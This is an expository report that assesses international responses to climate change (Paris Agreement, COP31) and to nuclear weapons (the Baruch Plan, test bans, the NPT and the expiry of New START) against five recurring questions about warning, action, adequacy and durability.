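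Countries failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen in 2009, and began listing whatever cuts they were willing to make. The Paris Agreement formalized that practice. Every country, rich or poor, must submit a pledge, report on its progress and submit a new pledge every five years. Each country chooses its own pledge and is not legally bound to meet it. In the last hours of the Paris conference, American lawyers found that the text said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, and insisted on changing the word to "should". With "shall", President Barack Obama would probably have needed the Senate's consent to join.

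Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement gave up binding emissions targets so that the largest emitters would join. Nearly every government did, and they set a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Their pledges have never been enough to meet that goal, and the agreement does not require them to be.

### Failure or partial success?

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with the Paris goal every year. Its latest summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, counting each gas by its warming effect. Over the previous decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. UNEP concludes that governments can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without first going well past it. In the best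 case still possible, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then fall. That would require a 45% cut in emissions by 2035, but the new national pledges would deliver 11 to 15%.

It would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, more than eight years of fossil emissions at the present rate. According to the Global Carbon Project, all the removal methods newer than planting trees together currently offset less than thirty minutes of fossil emissions each year.

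UNEP expects the world to be 2.8°C warmer than in pre-industrial times by 2100 under current policies. It expects 2.6°C of warming if countries keep their pledges, as the Associated Press reporter Seth Borenstein writes in *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). In *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), Climate Action Tracker, a group of independent analysts, projects 2.7°C under current policies and says government action has stalled for five years.

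The hopeful reading is that the outlook has improved. In 2015 Climate Action Tracker estimated that the policies then in place would lead to about 3.6°C of warming, nearly a degree more than it estimates now. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 but have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have each become about 90% cheaper since 2010, and people have installed solar and wind power faster than even the most optimistic forecasters expected. Hausfather and Pierre Friedlingstein report in Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause.

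Many older forecasts of 4 or 5°C assumed an enormous expansion of coal that was never likely, as Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out in *Nature* in 2020, so comparing those forecasts with today's exaggerates the progress since 2015. But Ryan Katz-Rosene notes in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026) that carbon dioxide emissions are running above all the main baseline scenarios that climate modellers have just drawn up, including the one labelled "High".

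How much of the improvement is due to policy? Nobody has a clean answer, and the main sources attribute different things:

- **UNEP, on projected warming.** Its estimate for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reports that a third of the drop came from a change of method and the rest from updated national plans and new measures. The estimate for pledges fell by the same amount, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put 0.1°C of that down to method and expected America's withdrawal from Paris to cancel another 0.1°C. In 2026 the estimate for current policies did not fall at all.
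- **UNEP, on emissions.** In 2026 it reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies. Those aimed at electricity had cut the sector's emissions by an average of 9% compared with having no such policy, according to EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026).
- **The Global Carbon Project.** It projects a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions in 2026 and credits both the growth of solar and wind power and the Iran conflict, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut oil use. It does not divide the credit between them. The range runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so there may be no fall to explain.
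- **Climate Action Tracker.** It sees no recent fall in projected warming from current policies. Its figure rose slightly in 2026, mostly because of better data.

These accounts probably give policy too little credit, because they treat cheap technology as separate from it. Solar power was expensive until governments paid people to buy it, above all in Germany, where a 2000 law guaranteed producers a high price. Chinese manufacturers then expanded with heavy state support. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik studied the fall in solar panel prices between 1980 and 2012, and Trancik attributed about 60% of it to policies that enlarged the market. Most of those policies were national, and several important ones came before the Paris Agreement. UNEP nonetheless says the agreement played a key role in lowering projected warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end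 of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

The two readings use nearly the same numbers but different standards. Compared with what would have happened with no policy, the response has achieved something, perhaps close to a degree of avoided warming if governments hold their course. It has so far failed the stricter test applied to the ozone treaty, which measures the response against the danger. Partial success is still valuable because climate damage increases with warming, and 2.8°C is much less harmful than 3.6°C. A partial response would be less useful against a threat that did all its harm at once.

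### The American withdrawal and the Antalya conference

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, both times under President Trump. The second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, and a separate exit from the 1992 convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Leaving the convention matters more for the future because only its members can belong to the Paris Agreement. President Biden rejoined the agreement within weeks of taking office in 2021, but a later president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that would need another Senate vote.

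Anne Olhoff, the lead author of UNEP's report, told Borenstein that the change in American policy would probably add 0.1°C to warming by 2100. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing America's targets would add 0.06 to 0.07°C. The two estimates are not fully independent, since UNEP used Climate Action Tracker's data. Johan Rockström of the Potsdam Institute thinks the true effect is larger because other countries reduce their efforts when the largest historical polluter does little. Neither estimate includes this response, which is another example of the collective action problem.

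The annual UN climate conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Before it began, Nevitt (2026, *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*) expected people to judge it less by its results than by who took over the leadership role the United States had left, but nobody took it over. The Turkish and Australian chairs proposed an "Antalya pact" without clear references to curbing fossil fuels, and the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

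Observers disagree about who was to blame. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) points to a small group of countries that blocked any language on fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out, and says many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak terms on finance. Both accounts fit a process in which a few governments can stop everyone else, because members of the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule and so decide by consensus. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, two-thirds of the parties can tighten its limits.

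Delegates still settled 36 agenda items before the conference closed on 22 November, two days late, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Carbon Brief judges several of the results limited or procedural. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries backed a target for electricity to supply 35% of consumers' energy use by 2035.

### The five questions

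1. **When was the first credible warning?** Johnson's advisers gave it in 1965. Arrhenius had worked out the mechanism in 1896 but saw no danger in it.
2. **When was the first binding action?** Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990, 25 years after the warning. Governments took 32 years to agree on a treaty with binding cuts, and it came into force only in 2005.
3. **Was harm visible by then?** In 1990 scientists could measure the warming, but hardly anyone could point to damage it had caused. By 2005 a heatwave had killed tens of thousands of Europeans, and Peter Stott and colleagues had calculated that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a summer. The first steps were preventive and weak. Most of the larger ones have been reactive.
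4. **Was the action enough?** No. The world is on course for nearly twice the warming that governments said in Paris they would try not to exceed.
5. **Did it last?** Only in part. Kyoto's final targets ran out in 2020 and nobody replaced them with new binding ones. Paris survives without the United States, while Canada and New Zealand are also reversing some of their policies, according to Climate Action Tracker. The fall in the price of solar power and batteries is likely to prove more durable, because people now buy them to save money.

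## The failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control, 1944 to 1949

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international agency controlled the uranium and factories needed to make more. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should give up its bombs first. The two governments never agreed on which step should come first, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

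Unlike the ozone negotiators, people who wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race could not safely start with a weak treaty. They had about four years after the first bomb exploded, and a partial agreement might have left one side vulnerable to the other.

### Early warnings, most of them secret

Szilard had kept his chain-reaction patent secret. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, he asked physicists in America, Britain and France to withhold related results too, because he feared Germany would use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. In April 1939 they reported in *Nature* that each splitting atom releases about 3.5 neutrons, more than enough to sustain a chain reaction. Their refusal ended the pact, because the other physicists gained nothing by withholding results that a rival was about to publish.

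In August 1939 Szilard changed course: he helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb, and he lobbied for an American programme. American journals began holding back papers on fission in 1940, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed their absence and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating controls, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). He warned of an arms race but did not explain how controls would work. Roosevelt let Bohr leave believing he had made an impression. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", and in September the two leaders agreed to keep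 the project secret and have Bohr watched.

In June 1945 seven scientists, including Szilard, at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent the government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb. The scientists thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island, because they thought a surprise attack on Japan would make it very hard for other countries to trust America to help abolish the weapon. A panel of senior physicists advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and the government bombed Japan without one.

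The Chicago scientists forecast the arms race well. Stalin ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. But the scientists underestimated how quickly bombs would become powerful. They expected bombs equal to 20,000 tons of TNT within ten years, and the first test reached about that size five weeks after they wrote.

### Why inspection would not be enough

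In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command, to work out a policy. Five consultants did most of the work and finished in March. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, and their main author was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb.

The consultants unanimously rejected the plan they started with, which was to ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to check. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that making fuel for power stations involves largely the same steps as making explosive for bombs. A country could legally do most of the work for a bomb, and only its good faith would keep it from going further.

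Inspectors would therefore have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, a factory for concentrating the explosive form of uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. They would also need to know as much as the operators, because nobody can look for a device whose principle they have never heard of. Yet few first-rate scientists would want to spend their careers searching for evidence of bad faith.

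The consultants proposed taking all the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, the two raw materials. It would mine and refine them, run the large reactors and separation plants, and do its own research on explosives so that no government could get ahead of it. Countries could still run small reactors on fuel leased from the Authority.

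Ownership was meant to make violations easy to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would break the rules, and an inspector who found one would not have to work out whether the ore was for peaceful purposes. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own, as the chapter on the agency's functions in Atomic Archive's copy sets out.

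The plan had two technical weaknesses. It relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element so that it would not readily explode. The consultants admitted that a skilled effort could reverse the process, but they still overestimated how well it would work, especially for plutonium. They also assumed that uranium was scarce enough to control. By the 1950s prospectors had found far more of it, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026).

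The plan also had a political weakness, which mattered sooner. If the plan collapsed, the Soviet Union would have no bombs to fall back on, while one of the consultants' six tests for a good plan was that a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure (Atomic Archive). The consultants left the timetable for giving up American bombs to negotiators, but promised readers that the United States would hold "a favorable position" throughout the transition (Atomic Archive).

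### What Baruch changed, and Gromyko's reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it. He reduced the Authority's control over mines and left more to private industry, but his most important additions were provisions for punishment.

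In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of any country that broke the agreement. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council, including action against itself. Baruch insisted that the veto should not protect a country that broke the atomic agreement. He wanted to avoid delay because he thought a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

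Critics, including Acheson, thought Baruch was wrong to make the veto the issue. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not help. The demand required the United States to give up little of practical value, but it asked the Soviet Union to surrender its main protection in an organisation where America's friends had most of the votes.

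Baruch changed less about the order of events. As in the consultants' plan, the United States would give up its bombs late in the process. It would stop making them, dispose of its stock and hand over its manufacturing knowledge only after countries had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set the penalties for violations. Meanwhile, one of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's.

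Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal five days later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| Uranium mines | Authority runs them | Authority controls them, by varying means | Governments keep them |
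| Violations | Early warning lets others respond | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto intact at the UN |
| Existing bombs | Given up late, on a timetable still to be negotiated | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

The American and Soviet governments each asked the other to take the larger risk first. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

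### From the first vote to the Soviet bomb

Both countries kept working on atomic weapons while they negotiated. American forces exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that July. In October Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, attacked the Baruch Plan before the UN General Assembly as a way to keep the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

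Soon afterwards the Soviet position seemed to soften. Molotov asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed on 9 November. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, discusses their telegrams. A month earlier, the scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn had warned Molotov that the Soviet case looked weak because the Soviets appeared to oppose any verification. Molotov's offer kept inspection within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

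On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still veto it. The plan was effectively dead by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Gromyko offered periodic inspections that June, but the Soviet Union still rejected international ownership. By 1948 the Americans wanted to suspend the Commission's work. In a Security Council debate recorded by the United Nations, the Ukrainian delegate accused them of trying to wreck the effort to ban the bomb.

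The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 16 September the Security Council passed the Commission's latest papers on to the General Assembly. Truman announced the Soviet test a week later. The Commission had stopped work by then, and the Assembly formally dissolved it in 1952.

### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had enough causes that removing one would probably not have saved the talks. But some causes mattered more than others.

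Stalin's decision to build a bomb is the hardest obstacle to dismiss. He made it in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. A recollection that old is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the dates and with the telegrams in which Stalin and Molotov carefully worked out their public position. Holloway cautions that this care does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

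The American terms did protect the American monopoly. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained in 1946 that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its research and its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. That was a good reason for Stalin to refuse this plan, but it doesn't show whether he would have accepted a fairer one.

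Goodwill alone would not have solved the problem of verification. Inspectors with enough freedom to find a hidden bomb factory in the Soviet Union would also have learned where to attack. American planners in the late 1940s knew so little about the country that they had great difficulty choosing targets, so Soviet secrecy was a real military defence. But that secrecy also left the American government unable to trust a Soviet promise, and the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, surprised most American planners. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. Satellites, which did not exist in 1946, later eased this problem for some treaties.

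Cynicism was another obstacle. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, American leaders were negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet side wanted propaganda and information about the American programme. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to one that required real concessions. But the consultants who wrote the original plan seem to have believed in it, and Truman was at least interested early in the year. His interest faded as he lost confidence in Soviet intentions, so the cynicism seems partly a result of the other obstacles. It weakened the talks, but they would have been in serious trouble anyway.

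### Public opinion, secrecy and expert advice

Public opinion first helped the idea of international control and then hurt it. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit himself to the principle in late 1945, before his diplomats had asked for anything in return. But in a poll that September, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. Support also depended on what pollsters asked. In October, only 17% favoured control through the Security Council, but 67% wanted the main powers to agree never to use the bomb. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 weakened support for cooperation among both voters and officials.

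The belief in an atomic secret was mistaken. Scientists repeatedly explained that the basic physics was public and that the difficulty lay in industry and engineering, but they persuaded few people.

Real secrecy did more damage, because it kept American officials from testing their own assumptions. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He believed the United States and its allies could corner the world's good uranium, but he treated that effort as a state secret, so few people could challenge his reasoning. Secrecy rules stifled Szilard and two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who expected a much earlier Soviet bomb. The Chicago scientists had already warned that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, very likely had uranium somewhere.

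Groves's forecast made waiting seem safe, because the United States had little reason to trade away its atomic monopoly in 1946 if it would last until the 1960s. Military planners also knew little about their own country's arsenal. One plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

Scientists influenced policy, but their influence did not last. Without Oppenheimer the consultants could hardly have written their plan, since most of the others knew almost nothing about atomic energy. Scientists also forecast the Soviet bomb far better than Groves did. They were less effective at politics. Many spent much of 1946 fighting for civilian control of atomic energy at home, which left them less time for the international plan, and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. Truman, who had met Oppenheimer in October 1945, dismissed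 him as a "cry-baby scientist". The experts were also sometimes wrong about the technology, as with their hopes for denaturing.

Zaidi and Dafoe recommend giving technical experts a central role and urge them to learn politics. The advice is sensible, but this case offers only mixed support for it. Better-informed Americans might have felt more urgency about reaching a deal, but they would still have needed Stalin's agreement.

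### Could a better offer have succeeded?

The United States would have given up little by dropping its demand about the veto, and doing so would have removed one source of disagreement. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were "cautiously interested" in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan before Baruch altered it. That is some evidence for a missed chance, but being interested in a plan is much less than agreeing to admit foreign inspectors and hand over uranium mines. Skobel'tsyn expected any international agency to be American in practice, and the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have needed an even more powerful agency than Baruch's did.

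The United States could also have offered to give up its bombs sooner. That would have met the main Soviet objection, but American leaders saw the bomb as their way to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. A treaty would also have needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The concessions most likely to interest Stalin were therefore unlikely to pass in Washington.

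Bohr's proposal is harder to judge because nobody tried it. Telling Stalin about the project in 1944 would have given away less than Churchill feared, since Soviet spies were already reporting on it. No known document shows whether openness would have reduced Soviet suspicion or just led Stalin to start his crash programme a year earlier.

Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or leaders who cared far more about the long-term danger. They also point out that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Some people at the time thought force was the only solution. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for at least threatening war. But the United States had too few bombs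 and knew too little about Soviet sites to be confident of success, and its voters had just been through a world war.

### The five questions

1. **When was the first credible warning?** Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt privately in 1944, and the Chicago scientists wrote their secret report in June 1945. By the stricter test of a public warning, the date is August 1945. Bohr published his in *The Times* on the 11th, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki.
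2. **When was the first binding action?** Governments never agreed on one in these talks. The US Congress did pass a binding law in August 1946, but it tightened secrecy and stopped the sharing of atomic information even with Britain.
3. **Was harm visible by then?** Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the bomb could do. The arms race was still mostly a forecast, so the attempt to stop it was preventive, even though it followed the most destructive warning shot imaginable.
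4. **Was the action enough?** No. The two countries went from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, but these talks cannot take the credit for that.
5. **Did it last?** There was no agreement to keep. The closest successor to the proposed Authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear plants but does not own the mines or the dangerous factories.

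## Nuclear arms control treaties and the end of New START

After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped seeking a single agreement to remove the nuclear danger and began negotiating over parts of it. Between 1963 and 2010 they agreed to limit tests, missile defences, missiles and finally warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this left both countries' long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972.

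### Fallout, Cuba and the first treaty

On 1 March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger area. The world learned what had happened when the boat returned to port with 23 contaminated men (National Security Archive, *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, 2014). India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The American military chiefs rejected this because they thought the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union would cheat.

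Fallout also reached people far from the test sites. It contains strontium-90, which the body absorbs like calcium and deposits in bones and teeth. Researchers in St Louis collected baby teeth and found about 50 times as much strontium-90 in those of children born in 1963 as in those of children born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*.

Talks on banning all nuclear tests began in 1958, and the American, British and Soviet governments stopped testing for nearly three years while they negotiated. The talks stalled over inspections, as earlier talks had in 1946. Instruments outside a country can detect an explosion in the air, but an underground one can look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and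 Boese, 2003) reports that testing resumed in 1961 and that the nuclear powers exploded a record 178 devices in 1962.

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. After nearly two weeks in which war seemed likely, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. That December he offered to allow two or three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted more. In May 1963, according to the IAEA, 34 US senators proposed a resolution urging a partial ban. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July, comparing American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice and leave the bacon. But he accepted a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. Negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days.

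Khrushchev's government had rejected a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, so better detectors are unlikely to explain why he accepted one within two years. The Cuban missile crisis, which gave warning of nuclear war, is a more plausible reason.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. To win the military's support, President John F. Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests. Kimball and Boese add that public pressure for a complete ban weakened once the most visible harm had gone.

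### Kennedy's forecast and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy also hoped a test ban would stop more countries from getting the bomb. Four had it in March 1963, when he told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). Nine countries have it today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

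The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons but requires them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return may have civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these members use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The treaty has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

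The inspectors originally looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running a secret bomb programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. Many countries have since agreed to let them look more widely.

The NPT is only part of the reason the number of nuclear-armed states has stayed at nine. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs, and American pressure helped to end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Still, a government is more likely to go without the bomb if it can check that its neighbours are doing the same, and the treaty made those checks possible. Kennedy's forecast described what might happen "unless we are successful", so its failure to come true does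 not show that he was being alarmist.

### What the treaties limited and how countries checked

| Treaty | What it limited | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | No tests in the air, in space or under water | Each side's own detectors | In force |
| NPT, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | International inspectors | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | 200 missile interceptors each, later 100 | Satellites | US left in 2002 |
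| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspections | Ended in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, inspections and data exchange | Expired in 2009 |
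| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | No nuclear explosions anywhere | Global sensors, with inspections once in force | Never in force |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Satellites, inspections and data exchange | Expired in 2026 |

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences. Each side feared that the other might strike first, destroy most of its missiles, and then shoot down the few it fired back. If one side improved its defences, the other would therefore want to build more missiles. Keeping both sides vulnerable would remove that reason to expand.

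Satellites made the 1972 agreements possible because each side could use them to count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried. SALT I froze the number of launchers, so both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a separate target. The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing for another 14 years.

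Soviet leaders had refused for four decades to allow the inspectors needed to count warheads, until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them in the INF Treaty. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's officials, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors picked a missile, and their hosts opened it and let them count the covered warheads. The two countries also exchanged detailed lists of their weapons and told each other when they moved them.

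The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a working detection network but is not in force. It can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States, China and several others have not. Its sensors can identify explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. In February 2026 American officials accused China of secretly conducting a smaller test in 2020. The sensors had picked up two faint tremors, but the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, said it was not possible to determine their cause from those data alone. Inspectors could investigate such a claim only if the treaty were in force.

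### Did the treaties shrink the arsenals?

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83%. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit recent treaties. The Cold War was ending, and both sides had far more weapons than they could use. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through public announcements, without a treaty. START I and New START limited deployed weapons but did not require either country to dismantle warheads.

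The treaties made the cuts to long-range forces easier to trust and harder to reverse, but those cuts have nearly stopped. The total number of warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling ones they retired long ago. The number available for use, now about 9,745, rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

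### How the limits ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. According to the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for such treaties, President George W. Bush's government thought the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

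The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build as many of the banned missiles as it liked.

New START nearly expired in 2021, but President Joe Biden, two weeks after taking office, extended it for five years. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. Both sides then stopped exchanging data. Russia mostly kept to the numerical limits, although the US State Department thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

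On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On the day the treaty ended, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. A few days later Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

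### The case for a different treaty

The American government argues that New START covered too few weapons and too few countries. The treaty did not limit short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has nearly 1,800 tactical warheads, while the United States deploys about 100 in Europe. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called this imbalance an "intolerable disadvantage".

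China's nuclear buildup is another argument against a treaty with Russia alone. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. By about 2030, China could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States. An American force large enough to deter Russia might not be large enough to deter both countries at once, and a treaty with Russia alone would stop the United States from expanding that force.

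Critics reply that the US force is already large enough. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argues in *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) that more than 1,550 warheads on nearly 700 missiles and bombers can deter any adversary, and that adding more would lead Russia and China to do the same. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia has in its military stockpile.

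An unlimited competition might not favour the United States. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both sides began loading extra warheads onto existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines, but that this would take many months or longer. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Either country could load hundreds more onto bombers much sooner.

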